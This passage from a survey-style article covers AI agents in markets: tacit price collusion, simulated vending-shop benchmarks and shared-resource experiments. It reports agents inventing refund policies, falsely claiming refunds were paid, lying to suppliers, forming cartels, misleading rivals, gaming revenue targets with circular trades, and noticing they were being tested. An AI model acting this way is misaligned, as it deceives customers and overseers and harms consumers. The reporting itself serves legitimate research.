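Several of the others charged high prices because they misjudged the market. Multiplying every price and cost by ten, as if the currency had changed, should make no difference to a cartel. With Qwen3-8B, the price went from well above the monopoly level to about equal to it, so the model apparently tended to pick certain numbers.

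These results weaken one piece of evidence from the GPT-4 experiment. Fish and colleagues found that after a rival lowered its price by $1, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own by about 10 cents on average, which they read as consistent with punishment. By Tran and Yu's measure, a seller with no interest in punishment would lower its price by more than that, though the comparison is rough because the two teams calculated the response differently. The GPT-4 agents did set high prices, but the reason is uncertain.

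The reason prices stay high affects whether a new competitor can profit by undercutting them. Tran and Yu also trained a model against a rival that copied its last price. This model learned to keep its price high but never to punish price cuts, and two copies of it earned the same profits as the two copies that matched each other's cuts. A new competitor could undercut the pair that never punished and keep the gain. A large cut against the other pair would set off matching cuts and lose the competitor money, at least in the four of nine training runs where the model learned to punish cuts effectively.

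### Objections and evidence from real markets

Most of these experiments involve two to four agents in a market that hardly changes. Goldstein argues that such simulations are credible because AI agents, unlike people, don't know whether they are in an experiment. The software may behave the same way outside the experiment, but a real market has new products, changing costs and buyers who look elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues point out that when a rival's costs can change privately, a seller cannot tell whether a price cut is cheating or a response to lower costs, which may make collusion harder to sustain.

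Slow learning is a weaker objection to the concern that pricing agents will learn not to compete than it was in 2020. If a round lasts five minutes, 850,000 rounds of learning take eight years. Firms can train sellers in advance, but the training transfers poorly to new opponents. When Calvano and colleagues changed the opponents of trained sellers, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, though the sellers regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models remove most of this obstacle, as do financial markets, where millions of rounds can pass within days.

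Whether pricing agents learn to compete also depends on the algorithm they use. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven common learning methods other than Q-learning in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB, which favours options it has tried too rarely to judge. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the highest allowed.

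Language models in the same market could either keep prices high or compete. Agents that set a price every round using a full record of their rival's prices kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds gradually moved towards competition when they faced copies of themselves. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. An engineer might choose between these designs to save on computing costs without considering the effect on competition.

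Many experiments use identical agents, which probably makes coordination easier. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings. They argue that real traders would also stick to similar basic algorithms, since an upgrade by one would start a race that wiped out everyone's profits. This seems optimistic, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. A better reason to expect similarity is that many firms buy from the same few suppliers. However, Fish and colleagues also found high prices when sellers used different pricing agents.

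Field evidence is thin. In the best-known study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined German petrol stations. In local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all of them had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour, and they couldn't see how the software worked. Fish and colleagues also cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain that, but so could software that is better at finding out what customers will pay.

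Some evidence suggests that pricing algorithms can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, reports findings that rent-setting software makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better demand forecasts undermine cartels because a firm that expects a busy period has more to gain from undercutting its rivals. There is no comparable field evidence for AI traders because researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

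Not everyone calls this behavior collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. The objection is legally fair, because competition authorities usually need evidence of an agreement, but customers pay the same high prices whatever the behavior is called. Agents that can communicate may also reach real agreements, as some did in a simulated shop.

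The law may hold owners at least partly responsible. Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Asking the model is a weak safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which was never possible with human managers. A forced price cut in the simulation would show whether the software punishes rivals. This test would not catch agents that keep prices high out of habit or miscalculation, which would require a different rule.

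## Agents running a simulated shop for profit

An agent that runs a whole shop can cause harm in more ways than one that only sets prices, because it deals with customers, suppliers and rivals and can gain at the expense of any of them. The best-studied example is a simulated vending machine from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The first agents to run it mostly failed because they misread their situation. Later agents understood their situation well and made far more money, but many also refused refunds, lied to suppliers or fixed prices.

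### From misread deliveries to a full year of trading

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine, ordered by email, and instructed a second program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting cash and unsold stock at wholesale price.

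Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. Bad runs usually began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date a supplier had emailed, before the goods had arrived. The agent then concluded that something had gone badly wrong instead of checking again later. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice.

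These failures were mainly factual errors. An agent that knew the goods would arrive in the afternoon would have waited, so the agent passes the all-the-facts test. A full memory doesn't explain the failures, because most of the models didn't stop selling until some time after their memory had filled up.

One weakness of the score was that it counted unsold stock at cost, so spending $100 on drinks left it unchanged even if nobody ever bought them. In the highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new goods instead of using what it had in storage, and it ended with no more cash than it had started with. Backlund and Petersson attributed this to mismanagement, not an attempt to exploit the score.

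Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. Stock left on the last day adds nothing to the score, so an agent does best by letting the shelves run empty in the final weeks, whereas an owner who planned to stay in business would keep them full. During the year, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

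### Refunds and the cost of thinking

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study how 20 models behaved in this simulation. Some agents ran alone and others in groups of four. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit for a year, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. According to an April 2026 Harvard Gazette article, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Soltes argues, based on the agents' written reasoning, that they did this deliberately to raise profit.

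The agents also paid a fee for each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so thinking cost them money. Their logs show that they considered refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes calls this behaviour myopic and compares it to the shortcuts people take.

It may also have been a correct calculation. Suppose that considering a request costs 5 cents and a refund costs $3. If refused customers keep buying as before, no decision about the refund can raise the agent's balance, so considering the request wastes 5 cents. Now suppose that half of all complaints are justified, and that ignoring a justified one loses $10 of later profit. Considering every request and paying the justified ones then gains an average of

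0.5 × ($10 − $3) − $0.05 = $3.45

per request. The fee would hardly matter. A small charge for thinking leads an agent to ignore complaints only if it expects almost nothing to depend on them.

Other tests using the same simulation found similar behaviour. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in its review of the year, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. The newsletter article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. A later model, Claude Opus 5, paid a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

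### Invented quotes, cartels and broken truces

Suppliers in the simulation bargain, which gives agents a reason to bluff. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The competitor matched the false price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Sol kept stock that its supplier had never charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

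In the Arena, agents also agreed on prices openly, so they did not need the silent coordination described in the previous section. Three agents in the Harvard study formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 truces with rivals. TechRepublic reports that it recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. This suggests that ignorance of the law was not the cause of its behaviour.

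Some agents acted directly against competitors. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's prices.

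In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents for misconduct, drawn from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. A language model classified the emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. Of the emails, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False claims were the most common, and every run had some misconduct.

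Agents that were short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misleading or coercive email, which would raise a 12.6 per cent chance to about 19 per cent. Agents that received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one. These are correlations, and agents in difficulty may also differ in other ways. But they suggest that lying to a rival can hurt an agent later, because the rival becomes more likely to lie back.

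### Who pays for each kind of behaviour

The instructions prohibited none of this behaviour, but a real shop also has to obey the law and deal honestly. By that standard, most of the behaviour isn't locally valid, so it falls outside the definition.

| Behaviour | Who pays | Locally valid in a real shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly refusing a refund that the shop doesn't owe | The customer, and the shop if the customer stays away | Yes |
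| Dismissing refund requests unread | The customer, and the shop if the customer stays away | No, because some of the claims may be valid |
| Inventing a policy or claiming to have paid a refund | The customer, and the shop if the lie comes out | No, it is a lie |
| Agreeing prices with rivals | Customers | No, it is illegal |
| Breaking a price truce | The rival, and the shop if a price war follows | Doubtful, because it breaks a promise, though customers gain |
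| Selling to a desperate rival at a high markup | The rival | Usually |
| Inventing a competing quote | The supplier | No, it is a lie |
| Buying stock that the shop never sells | The shop | Yes, if the agent knows what it already has |

The rows that involve lies or illegal agreements also show an agent pursuing a narrow objective, but ordinary rules can catch that behavior. For example, an auditor can compare a claimed refund with the bank record. An agent that openly refuses refunds leaves no such evidence, so it could refuse every optional refund for a year while staying polite and keeping accurate records. Whether that would eventually hurt the shop depends on how customers respond.

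### Whether a bad reputation costs the shop anything

In the original Vending-Bench, a formula determined each day's sales, and it took no account of how the shop had treated its customers. Every product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink normally sells ten units a day at $2, and each 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent, it sells 8.5 units at $2.20. The formula then adjusted for the day, month, weather and range of products, and added random noise. Andon Labs says sales in Vending-Bench 2 depend on similar factors, such as the day of the week, season, weather and price.

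If customers who are refused a refund are as likely to come back as any others, an agent scores highest by refusing every refund. This harms the customers, and the fault lies in the score, which doesn't count that harm. The same policy could ruin a real shop, so a high balance in the simulation is poor evidence that an agent would run a real one well.

Adding reputation to the simulation would only partly solve this. Suppose a refund costs $3, and a customer who is refused one never returns, which loses the shop 40 cents of profit a week. The refund pays for itself within eight weeks. In the last seven weeks of the year, however, the agent still scores higher by refusing, because most of the lost profit falls after the year ends and isn't counted. If only one in five refused customers leaves, the expected loss is 8 cents a week, and a refund improves the score only if at least 38 weeks remain.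 The score would also have to include the value of the shop's remaining customers at the end of the year.

But the score cannot fully explain the misconduct, because models scored the same way behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but still deceived suppliers and refused refunds. Li and colleagues found that a model's performance did not predict how often it sent misleading or coercive emails. The score rewards some misconduct, but a model's training also affects whether it misbehaves.

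Honesty may still reduce profits for some models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave up most of its predecessors' deceptive practices and also made less money. However, at its highest effort setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. That could explain the lower profit even if honesty had no effect.

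Agents can also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's closure was staged and that customers' complaints were test questions. It ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. An agent that believes its customers are fictional may also see little harm in deceiving them, so these tests are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

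### Other business simulations

Changing how success is measured can change the behaviour of even a well-behaved model. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a coffee roasting firm with a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, it proposed to a rival roaster that they sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue, but the payments would cancel out and both would have as much coffee as before. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two carried out such trades. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but always declined, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs.

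A profit target did not stop the circular trades when the accounts left the value of unsold stock unchanged. If a shop sells a kilogram of coffee that cost $10 for $1,000, it records a $990 profit, and the kilogram it buys in return stays on the books at $1,000. Nine such swaps would exceed the $8,000 target. Writing the coffee down to $10 a kilogram at the end of the period would cancel the profit. These trades are reward hacking more than a locally valid action, since the owner presumably wanted real sales.

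*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running up to four online stores, where a store's reputation affects its sales and about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol turned its starting 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, the best result of 18 models, but it ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud, a weakness not visible from its final balance alone. Most of the models also gained little from experience. Agents returned to an honest supplier for an item they had bought there before 8,647 times, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices over the year. Four models went bankrupt in some runs.

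*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can improve one part of a business while making the whole less profitable. Its agents manage 20 vending machines for 180 days. Fuller machines attract more customers, but each restocking visit costs 35 yuan. If a visit adds five sales that each earn 3 yuan, the machine is better stocked but the business loses 20 yuan. Four of the five models did worse than a simple rule-based program. Their gains on individual measures did not reliably increase the value of the business, because the costs of storage, spoilage and restocking visits used up the benefit.

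AutoVend also includes one harm to customers in the score. An agent loses 1,000 yuan for selling an expired product, far more than a snack could earn. A similar penalty for wrongly refused refunds would give an agent in Vending-Bench a financial reason to take complaints seriously, whether or not its customers remembered how they had been treated.

### The office shop that gave too much away

A real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius, with instructions to make a profit. *Project Vend* describes how customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense if almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and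 announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A discount for nearly everyone is effectively a lower price. If an item costs the shop $10 and normally sells for $12, discounting it to $9 loses a dollar on each sale. The discounts benefited customers but worked against the shop's goal of making a profit. Claudius had been told the relevant fact and had accepted it, so ignorance can't fully explain why it went back to offering discounts. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant whatever a customer wanted.

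In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better stock records and a system for tracking customers and orders. It also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Claudius then gave less away and the shop eventually made a profit, but possibly only because customers had tired of asking for deals. Neither target was enough on its own, because an agent could meet the first by cutting prices below cost and the second by selling almost nothing.

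Claudius gave in to customers, while later Claude models refused almost everything simulated customers asked for. The models, instructions and customers all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in behavior. Real colleagues who kept asking in person or by chat probably put more pressure on an agent than a simulated complaint by email. In both cases, the agent gave too little weight to the shop's future relationship with its customers and too much to an immediate gain, which was the customer's approval for Claudius and keeping $3 for the later models.

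Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In December 2026 the company introduced *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent their own businesses and sell to real customers. Five of the early ventures had together made 11 sales and lost $1,013. Because these customers are real, those who feel cheated can stop buying, but the ventures are too new to show how the agents treat customers over time.

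## Four agents drawing on a shared energy reserve

The shop agents mostly gained at other people's expense, but agents that draw on one limited resource can also harm themselves, as Hardin's herdsmen did. In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of one language model each had to keep a household supplied with electricity. When energy was scarce, they emptied a shared reserve that all four still needed.

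### How the reserve refills

Each household produces some of its own electricity. It has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day but needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short each night, and the four households together are 11 kWh short. Each can switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time demand. By day, an agent divides its household's surplus between its own battery and the shared reserve. At night, it decides how much demand to switch off, uses its battery and requests the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

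The reserve can hold K = 60 kWh and starts half full. When it contains S, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

the next day, where r sets the speed of regrowth. The rule comes from fisheries research. A fish population grows slowly when few fish are left to breed, and also when the water is crowded. Real batteries don't refill this way, but the rule gives the reserve a known best level. The slope of the formula, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero at S = K/2, so the reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. The peak yield is then r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4 a day.

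The demand-to-yield ratio ρ (rho) is the households' energy shortfall divided by the peak yield. With r = 0.611, the peak yield is 0.611 × 60/4 = 9.17 kWh, so a shortfall of 11 kWh gives ρ = 11/9.17 = 1.2. The next table applies the experiment's formulas to households that switch nothing off and request their full shortfall. They need only 1 kWh on the first night because their batteries start partly charged.

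| Round | Regrowth (kWh) | Drawn at night (kWh) | Left in the reserve (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 38.2 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 29.6 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 21.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 14 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |

The reserve shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, because it regrows more slowly once it is less than half full. An empty reserve doesn't regrow at all.

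To keep the reserve half full, the four households would together have to draw 1.83 kWh less each night (11 − 9.17), or 0.46 kWh less per household. Over the experiment's 24 rounds, each household would give up about 11 kWh. If all four draw in full, each gives up nothing for the first thirteen nights but will have gone without a total of about 28 kWh by the end.

### What the models did

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times in each condition. They changed only the reserve's regrowth rate, r, to move from abundance (ρ = 0.8) to scarcity (ρ = 1.1 and 1.2). In a further check, they made the reserve regrow faster (r = 0.90) and raised demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept ρ at 1.2.

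They measured the damage as a reserve gap: how far the reserve was below its best level, as a fraction of that level, averaged over all rounds. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below its best level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.2, faster regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
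| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Self-interested benchmark, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested benchmark, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

All three models preserved the reserve until demand exceeded the peak yield. At ρ = 1.1, the average reserve fell below its best level between rounds 8 and 12, and at ρ = 1.2, between rounds 5 and 7. In 29 of the 30 runs at ρ = 1.2, the reserve ran nearly empty before the end of the run. On average, this happened in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT.

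At ρ = 1.2, the households bought an average of 17 kWh from the grid with GPT, 28 with Grok and 40 with Gemini, at least 93 per cent of it in the second half of the run. Heavy use also reduced the reserve's capacity by 5 to 7 kWh. The shortage was larger than the grid purchases. With Grok, once the reserve was empty, the households together lacked 11 kWh a night, or more than 100 kWh by the end of the run, so they must have dealt with most of the shortage by cutting their electricity use.

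More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap at ρ = 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose to 0.463 and Grok's to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be chance.

### Why the researchers call this self-defeating

Each agent had instructions to maintain its own supply "for as long as the run lasts" and to keep useful charge in its battery for later rounds, so any shortage in those rounds counted against its own objective. The same four agents drained the reserve and then suffered the shortages.

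The group could have avoided the harm. With γ = 0.95, the planner benchmark keeps the reserve at or above its best level in every condition. Surprisingly, benchmark agents that each care only about their own household do too.

A rough calculation shows why patience can be enough. Suppose three households draw in full and the fourth makes up the whole shortfall by switching off 1.83 kWh every night. The benchmark treats a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so this costs the household 0.92 a night. If it doesn't save, the reserve is empty after round 14 and it has to buy 2.75 kWh every night from then on. Saving is better when

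γ¹⁴ × 2.75 > 0.92

which is true for γ above about 0.92. In the full calculation at ρ = 1.2, where all four households can adjust, the gap is 0.04 at γ = 0.93 and zero from 0.94 upwards.

At γ = 0.90, the self-interested benchmark drains the reserve almost exactly as Grok did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, but they caution that this describes the path of the reserve and does not measure a discount factor inside the models. Poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all have produced the same path.

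### Other explanations for the drained reserve

Grok seems to have covered each night's need without weighing the future at all, which is an even simpler description of its behaviour than impatience. Its gaps in the three scarce conditions were 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717, almost the same as the 0.356, 0.582 and 0.716 that households would produce if they switched nothing off and requested everything they lacked. The self-interested benchmark also fits less well in the test with faster regrowth, where all three models did far more damage than the benchmark does at γ = 0.90, so no single discount factor describes their behaviour.

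Missing information may have contributed to the overuse. The prompt warned the agents that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its capacity "for everyone, including you", but this wear was minor compared with the collapse in regrowth, which the prompt did not explain. It described "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which suggests that an emptier reserve refills faster. Below half full, an emptier reserve refills more slowly. The agents saw each day's expected inflow but had no record of earlier days, so they could not see that it was falling. The all-the-facts test would have been better if it had given them the formula. Still, Gemini overused the reserve much less when it reasoned for longer about the same prompt, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

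The benchmark has a weakness too, because its agents must follow one constant policy. An agent that switches nothing off at the start cannot begin doing so when the reserve runs out, and has to buy all 2.75 kWh from the grid. A flexible household would switch off demand then, as the models evidently did, which halves the later cost. With that change, the rough calculation has the fourth household preserving the reserve only if γ is above about 0.97. Self-interested agents with γ = 0.95 might therefore drain the reserve, and ordinary selfishness could explain more of the result than the benchmark suggests. The four households could still avoid the harm by sharing the saving, since each would give up only 0.46 kWh a night, which is worthwhile at any γ above about 0.88.

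The agents also didn't know when the run would end. If a run ends before about round 17, drawing in full leaves the households better off, so an agent that expected a short run had a reason not to save. But nothing in the prompt suggested one.

The agents also could not remember earlier rounds, so they could not respond to how others had behaved. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four cooperation games for up to 500 rounds. With no record of past rounds, these models hardly ever cooperated in two of the games. A record of two rounds raised cooperation sharply for most models, but longer records reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. One model's cooperation rate fell from 92 per cent when it could see two past rounds to 21 per cent when it could see eighty, because old betrayals stayed in view and prompted further retaliation.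 A short memory might therefore have helped the energy agents, but a full history could have made things worse.

Two of the three models are small and inexpensive, and the experiment provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. No group mixed different models, and the agents could not talk to each other.

### Agents that fish from a shared lake

Language-model agents had overused shared resources before, even when they could talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake goes from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's catch empties it. The simulation also has versions with sheep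 on a pasture and factories on a river.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, and its groups sustained the resource for a full year in 53 per cent of runs. Groups of smaller models often collapsed in the first month. These models are now old, and *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of four agents running the newer GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini survived all 12 months without overusing the resource.

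Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to agents being unable to work out the long-term effects of the group's actions. To test this, they added a sentence to each agent's memory with the largest sustainable catch and a warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The agents could have calculated this figure from the rules, so the sentence supplied a prediction they had lacked rather than a basic fact about the lake. The agents may also have taken it as a hint that the researchers wanted restraint.

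Planning in advance may also help. In Willis and colleagues' study of hundreds of agents, each model read the rules of a game, described a strategy for all 20 rounds and turned it into a program. One game had a shared resource that regrew. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which drained the energy reserve, wrote strategies that managed this resource well in groups of four, even when the prompt asked for selfish strategies. The energy agents had to decide one night at a time. The games also differ in other ways, including what the agents could see, so this comparison is only suggestive.

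### Larger groups

Good results in small groups may not carry over to large ones, because each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does as the group grows. That share is about a quarter in a group of 4 and a sixty-fourth in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users then tended to copy others whose agents had earned more. The researchers compared the resulting welfare with the best and worst possible in each game.

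| Game | Share of possible welfare, groups of 4 | Share of possible welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |
| Contributions to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 57% | 23% |

Selfish instructions dominated in the larger groups. Gemini's strategies were especially fragile, because even a group of 64 public-spirited ones achieved only half the possible welfare from the shared resource. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate. As an example of such problems already occurring outside simulations, Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' web crawlers, which competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of them offline.

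### Whether stronger reasoning helps

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round. The agents could keep their tokens or put them into a common fund, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. With all seven in one fund, a contributed token returns 1.6/7 = 0.23 to the giver and 1.37 to the other six combined. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

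That contrast has weakened with newer models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games that pit individual gain against group gain. When the agents played only once, all the recent models almost always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), however, compared 25 models in a repeated game and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was the best predictor of how much it cooperated.

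Some models withhold help even when the agents have a shared objective and lose nothing by sharing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that in tests with these conditions, OpenAI's o3 often reasoned privately about "leverage" and its bargaining position.

These results make more sense if reasoning mainly helps an agent find the actions that best serve its objective. An agent loses tokens in every round it contributes to the common fund, so a selfish agent that reasons well will contribute only if it expects others to respond. When cooperation is in an agent's own interest, reasoning should make it more likely to cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models always cooperated in a game where cooperating was the best choice for each player, while models without reasoning did not. The energy reserve falls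 between these two games because restraint benefits a household only after many rounds. Gemini's improvement fits this account, but the GPT and Grok results show that extra reasoning doesn't reliably make an agent look that far ahead.

The content of an agent's reasoning may matter more than its length. In the memory experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. With the longest memory, it cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. The selected examples nearly always ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. For several other models, removing written reasoning slowed the decline in cooperation.

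### Communication, penalties and binding agreements

Letting agents talk reduces overuse, as it did among the people in Ostrom's laboratory experiments. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most of the discussions, the agents had agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level.

Such an agreement depends on every member keeping it. When a newcomer that pursued only profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues replaced one of four agents with one that followed a planned strategy, such as lying about its intentions or buying in a panic. Groups of GPT-5-mini agents, which had always survived, then lasted six months on average.

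Penalties can discourage such behaviour, but imposing them takes resources. In one version of the common-fund game, agents could spend a token to take three from another member or to give one. The older non-reasoning models used rewards much more than punishments, unlike people in a similar experiment, and most of them still sustained high contributions. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini punished more and contributed 12.6 tokens on average. But its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The punishments probably explain part of this shortfall, since each one destroys four tokens in total.

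Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five GovSim agents propose laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the results. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel members. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75 per cent with laws and 52.5 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a harder condition, agents could have covered a later shortage by saving during early abundance, but only 5 per cent of communities survived, with or without laws.

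When the lake could not feed everyone, almost no communities survived with laws alone. Extended reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Every community that survived with extended reasoning had expelled members to reduce demand, whereas ten of the eleven that survived with the treasury kept all five members by sharing out the money.

Binding contracts worked best in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues. In one of their games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3, so each does better by refusing whatever the other chooses. Now suppose both sign a contract that requires anyone who refuses to give the other player 2. If the other player cooperates, refusing yields 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player refuses, cooperating yields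 0 + 2 = 2 and refusing yields 1. Even a purely selfish agent then does best by cooperating.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
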